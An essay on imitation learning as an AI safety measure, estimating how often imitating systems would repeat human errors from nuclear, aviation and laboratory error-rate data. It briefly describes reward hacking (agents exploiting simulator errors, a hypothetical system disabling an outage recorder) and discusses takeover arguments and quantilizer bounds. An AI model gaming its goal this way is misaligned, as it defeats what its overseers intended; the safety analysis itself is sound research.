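# Rare human errors in imitation learning and what they mean for AI safety

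## Imitating people as a safety measure

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by using records of how people acted. Suppose an electricity company has records of many thousands of occasions on which a substation operator was ordered to close circuit breaker A. In 999 of every thousand cases the operator closed A, and in the other the operator closed breaker B, which is next to A and looks identical. The Energy Institute's *Human error and non-compliance* (2011), a briefing note for industrial managers, gives this error as an example: the operator feels for the control, reaches too far and may never read the label. If the company trains a system on these records as well as possible and gives it the controls, the system will close B about once in every thousand orders to close A, because the operators did.

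Some proposals for safe AI rely on systems that imitate people, and others on systems that pursue a goal while staying close to what people would do. The risk from either kind of system is roughly the risk from the people themselves, multiplied by some factor. Engineers who study human reliability have measured how often people make mistakes in tasks like the breaker order, so we can put numbers on this risk.

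### How imitation learning works

At every step, the system receives a situation, which is whatever it can observe (such as gauge readings or an order from the control room), and chooses an action. The demonstrator is the person or group whose recorded behaviour the system learns to copy. The imitator is the trained system, which ideally chooses each action with the same probability as the demonstrator would. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, states that the imitator is not generally meant to do better than the demonstrator. Much of the method's appeal is unrelated to safety. People can show skills that nobody knows how to write down, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots.

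People do not always do the same thing in the same situation, so we can describe their behavior with an action distribution, which lists each possible action in a situation with its probability. For the order "close A", the operators' distribution is 0.999 for A and 0.001 for B, but it does not show that A is right and B is wrong.

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits the system to this list directly. For each recorded action the training program charges a penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the system had given to that action, and then adjusts the system to lower the total. Say the system gives B a probability q. Its average penalty per order is

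−0.999 ln(1 − q) − 0.001 ln q,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The lowest value of this expression is 0.0079, and it occurs at q = 0.001, the operators' own rate. A system that closed B ten times as often would pay 0.0146. One that closed B a hundred times *less* often than the operators would pay 0.0115, which is also worse. A system that never closed B would come last of all, since one recorded closing of B would cost it an infinite penalty. On these records, then, training pushes the system away from being more reliable than its teachers. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the assumption behind behaviour cloning openly: the expert acts optimally. Where the assumption is false, nothing in the method detects it.

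Chess programs built to imitate people reproduce some human errors and biases, but not all. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a program designed to predict both the good and bad moves of human players at different skill levels. It predicts bad moves better than the earlier Maia programs, though every model tested predicted them less accurately than good moves because people's bad moves are more varied. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in Maia, which matches more than half of human moves in a game with over thirty choices per turn on average. It found most of them, including a preference for captures and checks over quieter moves. However, Maia did not avoid moving pieces backwards any more than Leela, a strong engine not built to imitate people.

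### Why imitation looks safer than pursuing a goal

The usual alternative is to give a system a measurable goal and let it find the actions that score highest. Such a goal is a proxy that only approximates what the designers want. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) collects cases in which the approximation failed. A simulated humanoid, rewarded for walking, developed a bizarre gait. Other agents earned high scores by exploiting errors in their simulators, which was of little use outside them. These failures share a mechanism. A strong search covers actions that no designer thought of, and if some of them score well without doing what the designers want, the top-scoring action is likely to be one of those. The paper also cites a theoretical result that, when resources are limited and the goal leaves out something people care about, maximising the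 goal can reduce whatever it leaves out by an arbitrarily large amount.

In the substation, a system rewarded for keeping recorded outages low could do very well by disabling the recorder. Because no operator ever did that, a good imitator would give the action almost no probability, however well it might score.

The main attraction of copying people is that the copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do," as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano writes in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this idea to the worst case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

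Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which suppose that some part of the imitator acquires aims of its own and takes over the output. A different argument is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the optimal version and behave accordingly. They reply that the learner has to account for all of its data, and that people plainly do not plan optimally across all of it. A model that switched from human planning to perfect planning in a few special contexts would be more complicated than one that used human planning throughout.

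The argument looks strong for the outcome it addresses because that outcome has no human precedent. But operators have closed the wrong breaker many times, and the same reasoning predicts that a good imitator will make mistakes like that at roughly the human rate.

The formal guarantees follow the same pattern. A pure imitator is guaranteed to be about as safe as the demonstrator. Events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a version of this for a cautious imitator that hands the decision back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. An optimiser held near human behaviour is guaranteed to be at most some factor worse. The clearest example is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of human-like actions as ranked by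 its goal. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of work by Jessica Taylor, gives the factors. Choosing from the top tenth does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as drawing an action from the human distribution, and choosing from the top hundredth does at most 100 times as much. If picking the wrong breaker is the only possible harm, a human error rate of one in a thousand becomes at most one in a hundred in the first case and one in ten in the second.

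"About as safe as the demonstrator" also assumes that the imitation is good in the respect that matters, which a close match on average does not guarantee. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) describes systems trained to copy a controller for a simulated nuclear reactor. The demonstrator was an optimising program that kept within its safety limit in all 1,000 test runs of 48 simulated hours. The copies differed from its commands by less than one per cent on average, but when acting alone they broke the limit in between 2 and 8 per cent of runs. The closest copy kept within the limit in 95.3 per cent of runs, while a slightly less faithful one did so in 97.8 per cent. Since the demonstrator never broke the limit, the copies did not learn these failures from it. A system that imitated people would have failures of this kind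 as well as those it copied from people.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety engineers have a standard way of classifying human failures. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (Reason, 2008), a chapter by the psychologist who did much to establish this classification, sorts errors by intention. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did, but the plan failed to reach its goal, the error is probably a mistake. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, so it is not an error in this sense. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (HSE, 1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives an industrial example of each.

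A slip is a failure in carrying out an action, such as closing breaker B. In another case, a chemist calculating how much alkali a reaction needed accidentally swapped two figures. The reaction ran with 70 per cent of the necessary alkali, overheated and exploded, destroying the plant.

A lapse is a failure of memory. A tanker driver had almost finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when a telephone rang nearby. He ignored it for five minutes, then shut the valves and went to answer it. When he came back, he forgot to disconnect the hose and drove off, which broke the fixed pipework and lost about a tonne of the liquid.

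In a mistake, the person does the wrong thing believing it to be right. Some mistakes come from applying a familiar rule where it no longer holds. An operator who had often filled a certain tank knew that the job took about half an hour, but someone had since fitted a wider inlet pipe. When the high-level alarms went off early, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full yet, and it overflowed. Other mistakes happen when the person has no rule to apply. Reason gives the example of a junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose of a certain antibiotic.

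Violations are seldom malicious. In a study of Dutch railways cited by HSE, 95 per cent of the workforce thought they could not finish the work on time if they followed every rule. HSE's example of a rarer kind, the exceptional violation, is Chernobyl, where operators and engineers continued a test they should have abandoned once the reactor's power had fallen dangerously low. Accidents often involve several kinds of failure at once, and Reason uses Chernobyl to illustrate a slip, a mishandled control that was one necessary part of the chain of events.

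Recording only the best operators should help with mistakes that come from poor training. It does much less to prevent slips and lapses, which happen in familiar tasks that skilled people perform without much conscious attention. According to HSE's web guidance on human failure, training cannot eliminate slips and lapses.

### Copying behaviour and copying intentions

A behaviour-cloning system receives pairs of situations and actions. The chemist's figures, the driver's departure, the operator's silence towards the alarm and the railway worker's short cut all have the same format as competent work. The penalty described above is lowest when the system reproduces each of these failures at its recorded frequency.

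Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to learn from the same records. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) divides the field into methods that replicate behaviour directly and inverse reinforcement learning methods, which learn the hidden objectives behind the behaviour. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the learner first looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then for a way of acting that earns as much of that reward as possible.

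The obvious explanation of the substation records is that operators want A closed when the order is to close A. That accounts for 999 actions in a thousand, and the learner can treat the other one as noise, so it doesn't learn the slip. It doesn't learn the lapse either, because the tanker driver never meant to leave with the hose attached. Whether it learns the mistake depends on which goal it infers. If it infers that the operator wanted a full tank and no spill, it won't learn to ignore the alarm. If it infers that he wanted to fill for thirty minutes whatever the alarms did, it will learn the mistake as a goal. Violations are intentional, so a system that correctly infers the goals of people who cut corners to finish on time will put finishing on time above the rule.

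Developers may even want a system to copy human violations. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* relays an account by Business Insider, based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees. According to that account, workers labelling driving videos were told to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, so that the car would drive more like a human. If the account is accurate, the system was supposed to learn to break these rules.

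Copying intentions removes the first three kinds of failure at best, and even that depends on telling errors from intended actions. This is hard because errors are not random scatter around the intended action. James Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to strong habits that take over when attention is elsewhere. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route that he normally drove in a single-decker, and a low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. A learner with no data on the height of the bus would have taken him to be driving his usual route as intended.

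Inferring a reward function corrects some human errors, but it also removes the protection that made imitation attractive. The learner then maximises the inferred function, which is another proxy goal.

Christiano's essay shows why one might still want an imitator to do things a person wouldn't. In its example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95 per cent of the time and otherwise knocking the pile over. A robot imitating the person needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person never succeeds slowly. Christiano concludes that a real imitator isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that nobody should want that guarantee, since the user was hoping for slow success. An imitator that is less capable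 than its demonstrator may copy the demonstrator's errors more accurately than the successes.

### The question and its units

The risk from any such system is the demonstrator's rate of dangerous actions multiplied by the factor by which the system changes that rate. The rate of dangerous actions differs from the rate of errors because, as Reason points out, most errors have no serious consequences. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster, for example, is only mildly embarrassed. How often people err, how often their errors do harm, and how often a trained system would do either are separate quantities, and one can't be estimated well from another without working out how they are related.

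These small numbers are convenient to write as powers of ten. One in a thousand is 10⁻³, one in a million is 10⁻⁶, and three in a thousand is 3 × 10⁻³. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so a human rate of 10⁻⁶ multiplied by a factor of 100, or 10², is 10⁻⁴. Each rate also needs a unit of opportunity, such as an order. A rate of 10⁻³ per order means ten wrong breakers a year in a company that issues ten thousand orders annually.

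Theorists prefer to compare two action distributions using logarithms. If a system takes an action more often than people do, the natural logarithm of the ratio gives the difference in units called nats. Ten times as often is 2.3 nats, and a thousand times as often is 6.9. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the actions that the system takes. Christiano's robot fails every time where the person fails one time in twenty, so it is 3.0 nats away from the person. A substation system that closed B on every order would be 6.9 nats away from the operators, so a limit of seven nats per order would allow that. A limit of a tenth of a nat would still allow about 37 wrong closings in every thousand orders, where the operators make one.

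## How often people err

One wrong breaker in a thousand orders is close to the rate at which people make such errors in practice. Preischl and Hellmich worked out from plant records that staff at German nuclear power plants who had to operate a control on a panel, with similar controls within reach, chose the wrong one 7 times in 8,058. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra list that count with error rates from simulators, cockpits, control towers and laboratories in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where they work, collects such figures because it has to judge how likely a plant's operators are to fail in an emergency.

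The human error probability of a task is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Someone has to decide what counts as each, and the definition of an opportunity alone can change the probability by a factor of ten.

### Choosing the denominator

According to one count in the NRC's collection, air traffic controllers made about 800 recorded operational errors in 40 million operations, which is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per operation. Another count has 290 errors in 1.4 million shifts, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per shift. A shift contains many operations, so it offers more chances to go wrong, and the higher figure does not mean that anyone was more careless. (The counts come from different studies, so their ratio is not the number of operations in a shift.)

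If a task has n steps and each has error probability p, the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. For twenty steps with an error probability of 10⁻³ each, the probability for the whole task is about 2 per cent. An error rate quoted without saying whether it is per step or per task could easily be off by a factor of twenty.

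Even databases built for the same industry differ on this. SACADA, in which the NRC records simulator training, scores crews on training objectives, each covering several steps of a procedure. HuREX, its Korean counterpart, scores single steps. If a crew gets one step wrong in a five-step objective, that counts as one failure in one opportunity in SACADA and one in five in HuREX. The German figures are also somewhat uncertain, because nobody knows how many times a worker operated a control during one task.

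The numerator needs a definition as well. An operator may do the right thing too late, for example. The NRC's method gives lateness a probability of its own, Pt, and puts all other failures into Pc. The two combine as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt),

so a crew with a 1 per cent chance of acting wrongly and a 2 per cent chance of running out of time fails about 3 per cent of the time.

Some widely quoted figures give the share of failures that people caused, not the probability that a person will err. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) cites a finding that human performance problems accounted for 51 per cent of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. It also cites a general view that people cause 60 to 90 per cent of system failures in any industry. Nobody counted the times people did the same work and nothing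 went wrong, so a high share is compatible with careful staff and even more reliable machines.

### Plant records

*Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes a reliability engineer's ideal data, in which the same people repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical context, and then do so again in every other possible context. No such data exist. The German plant records are among the better substitutes because they include both the number of errors and the number of times the task was performed.

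Preischl and Hellmich identified human errors in the events that German plants had reported to the authorities, then worked out how often staff had performed each task. Among frequent tasks, workers skipped a step in a familiar sequence 3 times in 3,067, misremembered a piece of professional knowledge 2 times in 2,088, and forgot to operate a local valve once in 1,470. Error rates were higher for other tasks, at one in 490 for operating a circuit breaker in a switchgear cabinet under normal conditions, one in 33 for connecting a cable to a control cabinet, and one in 7 for transporting fuel assemblies.

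The probabilities in the tables are not quite these fractions. Seven divided by 8,058 is 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, but the tables have 8.9 × 10⁻⁴. Three in 3,067 is 9.8 × 10⁻⁴, and the tables have 1.03 × 10⁻³. A standard Bayesian calculation gives the printed values. It treats the true probability as unknown and starts with a spread of possible values called the Jeffreys prior, a conventional choice for someone with no other information. After k errors in n opportunities, the spread becomes a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. Its median, the value that the true probability is equally likely to lie above or below, is roughly

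(k + 1/6) / (n + 1/3).

For the wrong controls, the median is 7.17 divided by 8,058.3, or 8.9 × 10⁻⁴. The adjustment matters more when errors are few. One error in 1,347 gives a fraction of 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ and a median of 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. No errors in a thousand opportunities would give a median of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ rather than zero, which seems right because the absence of errors in that many opportunities does not prove that the error cannot happen.

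By the same calculation, there is a 90 per cent chance that the wrong-control probability lies between 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.6 × 10⁻³. For the forgotten valve, with its single error, the range is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.7 × 10⁻³, a more than twentyfold spread. Rates based on one error in seven or one in 33 show little more than that the task is harder than most.

The data also have biases that no formula removes, and these affect the estimated error rates in opposite directions. A task enters the analysis only if somebody reported an error in it, so tasks that always went well are left out, and the rates for rarely performed tasks are probably too high. But a worker who reaches for the wrong switch, notices and corrects the mistake has usually caused nothing to report, so the records miss an unknown number of slips.

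### Simulators, laboratories and expert panels

In a simulator the instructor sees every error, including those that would have had no consequences in a real plant. In SACADA's records, crews missed 4 of 1,872 alarms and failed 3 times in 870 to check an indicator correctly when the procedure told them to. These rates, 2.1 × 10⁻³ and 3.4 × 10⁻³, are a few times higher than the German plants' rates for frequent tasks. The tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence about how many errors go unrecorded in real plants.

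The NRC's best comparison of crews in simulators and real plants concerns a ruptured steam generator tube, which leaks radioactive cooling water into the steam circuit. The crew has to find the damaged generator and isolate it. In six real ruptures with a large leak, isolation took 18.5 minutes on average. In simulators, American crews took 19.0 minutes, and Korean crews took 19.8 in one simulator and 13.8 in another. The times agree well, but they don't establish that crews make errors equally often in both settings.

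Simulator runs are expensive, so the samples are small and the treatment of a single odd result matters a great deal. Four American crews also faced a harder version of the rupture, which another fault partly masked. They isolated the generator after 11.2, 24.5, 33.0 and 94.5 minutes. Xing and colleagues exclude the last crew from their average of 22.9 minutes because they attribute its delay to a cognitive failure, which their method counts under Pc. That is consistent with their definitions, but anyone who used the average to describe what crews do would leave out the most dangerous of the four results.

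Laboratory experiments are the best source on what makes errors more frequent, because the experimenter controls the conditions. But they measure rare errors poorly. Few participants repeat a task thousands of times, and most are students rather than licensed professionals.

When engineers have no counts of errors, they ask experts to estimate the rates, and the results are opinions however carefully they are collected. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for control-room emergencies whose error probabilities all came from a structured expert panel. The panel assumed that operators who have the right information and follow their procedures will reach the right diagnosis. This may be reasonable for a control room and wrong elsewhere, and a reader who sees only the probabilities cannot tell that they depend on it. Another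 group of experts estimated that staff at control stations outside the main control room would fail 4 per cent of the time when the controls were well designed and on one or two panels, and 86 per cent of the time when they were badly designed and spread over too many.

### The lowest rates in the NRC's collection

IDHEAS-DATA sorts errors into five classes by the mental function that failed: detecting a signal, understanding the situation, deciding what to do, executing the action, or coordinating between teams. Most of its 27 tables cover performance-influencing factors, which are conditions such as fatigue, time pressure or a poor display that change the probability of an error.

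The rates quoted here come from the earlier public draft by Xing and colleagues, which covers data up to 2019. The NRC released the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and a companion volume, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*, six months later.

One table gives the lowest error rates that people achieve. For detection and execution, they are mostly between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. For understanding, which mainly means diagnosing a fault, they are between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. The few figures on decisions are around one in a hundred. People are thus perhaps ten to a hundred times as reliable when they already know what to do as when they have to work it out.

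These figures are meant to describe ideal conditions, with enough time, clear displays, a familiar task, and people who check their own and each other's work. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any source meets all these conditions, so they adjust the rates. They divide a rate by 5 if no colleague checked the work, divide it by 5 to 10 if the task was complex, and multiply it by 2 to 10 if the count left out errors that people had corrected. This lowers the rate of missed alarms from 2.1 × 10⁻³ to roughly 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁴. After adjusting twelve figures for detection in similar ways, they settle on a lowest probability of 10⁻⁴. They also settle on 10⁻⁴ for execution, and on 10⁻³ for understanding, deciding and coordination.

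No one measured the 10⁻⁴ figure for detection directly. The lowest unadjusted measurements among the twelve are about 5 × 10⁻⁴, one of them from military operators who read meters more than 10,000 times. The only entries at 10⁻⁴ before adjustment are engineering judgements. The factor of 5 for missing checks is also doubtful. In simulator examinations from the same collection, the figures were 1.47 per cent without team checks and 0.73 per cent with them, which suggests a factor closer to 2.

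The unadjusted figures are better for estimating how often demonstrators err. Records of human work come from people working in whatever conditions they had, and the error probability for a rested, well-supervised person with a good display will be too low for most of them.

Office work can be more error-prone than panel work. People using a line-oriented text editor, an early kind of word processor that handles one line at a time, made errors at a rate of 5 × 10⁻³ per word, or five errors in a thousand-word document.

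### What conditions do to the rate

When a controller radios an instruction, the pilot reads it back so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. Prinzo and colleagues analysed thousands of these exchanges, and Xing and colleagues tabulate the results. Pilots made an error in 3.6 per cent of readbacks when the message had 5 items, 11 per cent when it had 11, 32 per cent when it had 17, and more than half when it had more than 20.

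Error rates rise with message length partly because a longer message has more items to get wrong. If pilots got each item wrong independently, an error rate of 3.6 per cent for 5 items would mean 0.7 per cent per item, and a message of 17 items would go wrong about 12 per cent of the time. The measured rate for 17 items is 32 per cent, which under the same assumption means 2.2 per cent per item. Each item is therefore about three times as likely to go wrong in the longer message, presumably because the pilot has to hold all the items in memory at once.

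Time pressure can greatly increase errors even when people have enough time. Leon and Revelle gave 120 students a hundred shape-analogy puzzles ("this shape is to that shape as this one is to which?"). Some students had no time limit. The others were told that each puzzle would soon vanish from the screen and that an unsolved one would count as an error, but only a fifth of the puzzles vanished, and only after an adequate time. Time pressure raised the error rate from 1.2 to 4.6 per cent on the easiest puzzles and from 8.3 to 37.5 per cent on the hardest.

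This does not apply to all work. In the experiments the NRC collected, time pressure and stress multiplied errors in understanding and deciding by 1.5 to 7, but errors in detection by only 1.2 to 2. Many execution tasks showed no effect, and people did slightly better under pressure on some practised ones. An operator in a hurry may close a breaker as reliably as usual but be several times as likely to choose the wrong one.

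Interruptions also increase some kinds of error and not others. Altmann and colleagues trained people to carry out a computerised procedure from memory, then interrupted them. Participants lost their place in the sequence 2 per cent of the time without an interruption, 4 per cent after a 3-second interruption and 14 per cent after a 22-second one. Once they had found the right step, they made errors in carrying it out 2 per cent of the time, whether or not they had been interrupted. The tanker driver who drove off with his hose attached had also been interrupted, by a telephone call.

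Practice may matter more than any of these. In the German records, workers skipped a step about once in a thousand times when they followed a frequently performed sequence. In a rarely performed sequence, they forgot a memorised step once in 48 times, and twice in 41 under moderately high stress. The increase under stress could be chance, since it is a difference of only one error, but chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between frequent and rare sequences.

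An average error rate can therefore hide large differences between situations. Suppose that operators err once in ten thousand orders on ordinary days but once in ten during an emergency, and that one order in a hundred comes in an emergency. Their overall rate is 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is similar to the German figures, but 91 per cent of their errors happen in emergencies. A human error probability averages over all the situations that the analyst has grouped together, whereas an action distribution is specific to one situation and would differ between an ordinary day and an emergency.

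### THERP and HEART

Before large collections of human error data existed, risk analysts had to estimate the probability of an error from a description of the task. Two of the older methods, THERP and HEART, are still the usual points of comparison.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998) calls THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, "the standard method". An analyst breaks the task into small steps, such as selecting a switch or reading a display, and looks up a nominal error probability for each in a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. The analyst then adjusts for conditions such as stress, allows for the chance that one error makes the next more likely, and combines the steps. The nominal probability of selecting the wrong control from a group of similar ones that differ only in their labels is 0.003, or 0.001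 if the controls stand in clearly marked functional groups. The German count for similar controls, 0.0009, is about a third of 0.003 and close to 0.001.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), a British method from the 1980s, assigns error probabilities to whole tasks. The analyst picks the closest match from a short list of generic task descriptions, each with a nominal error probability. This is 0.0004 for a completely familiar, well-designed and highly practised routine task, and 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task performed at speed by someone with no real idea of the likely consequences.

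A second list contains error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier M. It is 11 for a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, and 10 for a signal that is hard to pick out from its background. The analyst judges what proportion a of the full effect is present, and the multiplier becomes

(M − 1)a + 1.

If the routine task, with a base error rate of 0.0004, is done under half the full shortage of time and a third of the full difficulty with the signal, the multipliers are 6 and 4. The estimated error rate is then 0.0004 × 6 × 4, or about one in a hundred. An analyst who thought the shortage of time was complete would use 11 instead of 6 and get nearly double that estimate, and the method provides no way to decide which judgment is right.

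### Adding and multiplying conditions

HEART multiplies the effects of bad conditions together, as most methods do. The NRC's newer method mostly adds them. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published it for use in the agency's own assessments. It begins with a base probability that depends on three factors: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each of the other seventeen factors has a weight w, which is the error rate with the factor present divided by the rate without it. The base probability is then multiplied by

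1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … ,

and the analyst can divide the result by a further factor if the crew is likely to catch its own error.

When several things go wrong together, multiplying their effects gives a much higher error rate than adding them. If five conditions each triple the error rate, addition raises it by a factor of 11 and multiplication by a factor of 243. An error probability of 10⁻³ then becomes about 1 per cent with addition and 24 per cent with multiplication.

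Xing and colleagues favour adding the effects of separate factors over multiplying them, based on more than two hundred papers in which experimenters varied two or more factors, separately and together. They found that in most cases the sum predicted the joint effect well and the product was too high. Liu and Liu fitted both rules to results from 31 papers and reached the same conclusion.

Three experiments in the collection have enough data to test the rules directly. One measured the errors of drivers with much or little experience on easy or complex tasks. Another had pilots read instrument dials in a centrifuge, at two or four times normal gravity and in progressively dimmer light. The third is the puzzle experiment. In the table, the sum is the error rate with one factor plus the rate with the other, minus the rate with neither. The product is the two single-factor rates multiplied,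 then divided by the rate with neither.

| Experiment and factors | Neither (%) | One factor (%) | Other factor (%) | Sum (%) | Product (%) | Measured with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers: inexperience, complex task | 12 | 21 | 25 | 34 | 44 | 32 |
| Dials: high gravity, light cut to a tenth | 7 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| Dials: high gravity, light cut to a hundredth | 7 | 15 | 20 | 28 | 43 | 45 |
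| Dials: high gravity, light cut to a thousandth | 7 | 15 | 50 | 58 | 107 | 63 |
| Puzzles: time pressure, hard puzzle | 1.2 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 12 | 32 | 37.5 |

Addition predicts the results well for the drivers and for the dials in the darkest condition, where multiplication gives an impossible 107 per cent. Multiplication is much closer for the puzzles and for the dials at a hundredth of the light, though its predictions are still slightly too low. Even within the dial experiment, neither rule fits every condition.

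The puzzle results are weaker evidence against the NRC's method than they seem. Complexity is one of the method's three base factors, so the method multiplies the error rate for hard puzzles by the weight for time pressure, which gives 32 per cent. Xing and colleagues also describe an exception that may apply here. If two conditions draw on the same limited mental capacity, such as working memory, and one of them has nearly used it up, their joint effect can be far greater than the sum of their separate effects.

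The NRC asked the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to check whether its equation was appropriate, and in a later project the NRC interviewed the developers of other methods about how they handle the same problem. Addition may describe most combinations of moderate conditions quite well, but the exception is probably more important for rare and dangerous errors, because an accident sequence is likely to involve an unfamiliar, complicated situation in which people are also short of time.

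### Predictions against simulator crews

The International HRA Empirical Study tested methods of human reliability analysis (HRA). Teams of analysts used descriptions of emergencies to predict how likely crews were to fail at particular actions. Fourteen crews then went through the emergencies in a research simulator in Halden, Norway.

In the basic version of the ruptured tube scenario, the crews took an average of 15.9 minutes to isolate the damaged generator. The same crews, with the same training, took an average of 26.9 minutes in the complicated version, where a steam line broke at almost the same time and the remaining radiation indications failed, removing the usual clue. One of the fourteen crews exceeded the study's time limit in the basic version, and seven did in the complicated one. A method based only on the action, "isolate the generator", would have missed most of what affected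 the crews' performance.

Different teams' predictions for the same action commonly differed by a factor of ten or more, and analysts who used the same method also sometimes disagreed. The NRC and its industry partner, the Electric Power Research Institute, designed the panel-based method of 2017 partly to reduce this variation. The Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026) still cautions that the methods may seem straightforward but take significant expertise to apply credibly.

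A study of this size can check only large probabilities. If an action has a true failure probability of 19 per cent, all fourteen crews will still succeed about one time in twenty, so a perfect score cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten from one in ten thousand. The tests provide some evidence about hard diagnoses under stress, but almost none about the accuracy of nominal values such as HEART's 0.0004, which take thousands of repetitions to check.

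### What the counts leave out

The most obvious gap is unreported errors, most of which people probably corrected in time. For example, Xing and colleagues think that controllers and pilots correct most of their errors before these become recordable, and estimate that the air traffic rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per operation would be 5 to 10 times as high before correction. A corrected error still counts toward how often people err, even if the correction prevents harm. A recording of everything the operator did would contain the error and the correction, while an incident database would contain neither.

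Data on decision errors are scarce. Experimenters seldom have people make the same decision often enough to measure a small error rate, and operational records seldom separate a bad decision from a misunderstanding. The main exception is SACADA, where error rates are around one in a hundred. The lowest error rate the NRC adopted for decisions, 10⁻³, is thus ten times lower than the rates in most of the evidence for it. Data on modern equipment are also lacking, and the NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to review earlier studies for error data from fully digital control rooms.

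Calculating an error rate requires a count of opportunities, and some actions have no natural count. We can count orders to close breaker A and see how many went wrong, but it is much harder to count an operator's opportunities, in a quiet hour, to disable a safety system that nobody mentioned. Xing and colleagues leave such errors of commission, harmful actions that the situation did not call for, outside the structure of their collection, as an underdeveloped part of the field. Analysts who count only unintended errors also leave out deliberate violations. These omissions are serious for a system that copies people, because the most dangerous things a person might do are often of these kinds, and we cannot estimate their frequency from the rate at which people press the wrong one of two buttons.

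Most of the people in these counts are trained professionals who follow procedures and answer to supervisors. Demonstrators for an imitation system may be ordinary users or temporary workers. In the driving experiment, inexperienced people made errors on easy tasks 21 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for experienced people. Untrained demonstrators would probably make errors more often than the reactor staff.

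Finally, people can also make errors when compiling error rates. Xing and colleagues state that nobody had independently verified the entries in their draft, and they advise practitioners to verify them before use. One passage lists 3,588 control operations, but the tables list 8,058. Another passage gives the result of dividing 5 × 10⁻³ by 10 as 2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The table below gives the main rates from the collection by Xing and colleagues as errors per 10,000 opportunities, so 1 means 10⁻⁴. The type of opportunity differs from row to row, so a rate per shift cannot be compared directly with a rate per word.

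| Task and error | Errors per 10,000 | Denominator | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control, recorded operational error | 0.2 | Operation (40 million) | Operational records |
| Air traffic control, recorded operational error | 2 | Shift (1.4 million) | Operational records |
| Reading a meter wrongly | 5 | Reading (over 10,000) | Military operators |
| Forgetting to operate a local valve | 8 | Task step (1,470) | German plant records |
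| Choosing the wrong one of several similar controls | 8.9 | Control operation (8,058) | German plant records |
| Skipping a step in a frequent sequence | 10.3 | Recorded opportunity (3,067) | German plant records |
| Missing an alarm | 21 | Alarm (1,872) | SACADA simulator training |
| Editing text wrongly | 50 | Word | Study of a line-oriented editor |
| Forgetting a memorised step in a rare sequence | 245 | Recorded opportunity (48) | German plant records |
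| Reading back a message of 5 items wrongly | 360 | Message | Air traffic recordings |
| Losing one's place after a 22-second interruption | 1,400 | Resumption of the task | Laboratory experiment |
| Solving a hard puzzle wrongly under time pressure | 3,750 | Puzzle | Laboratory experiment |
| Reading back a message of more than 20 items wrongly | Over 5,000 | Message | Air traffic recordings |

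## From error to harm

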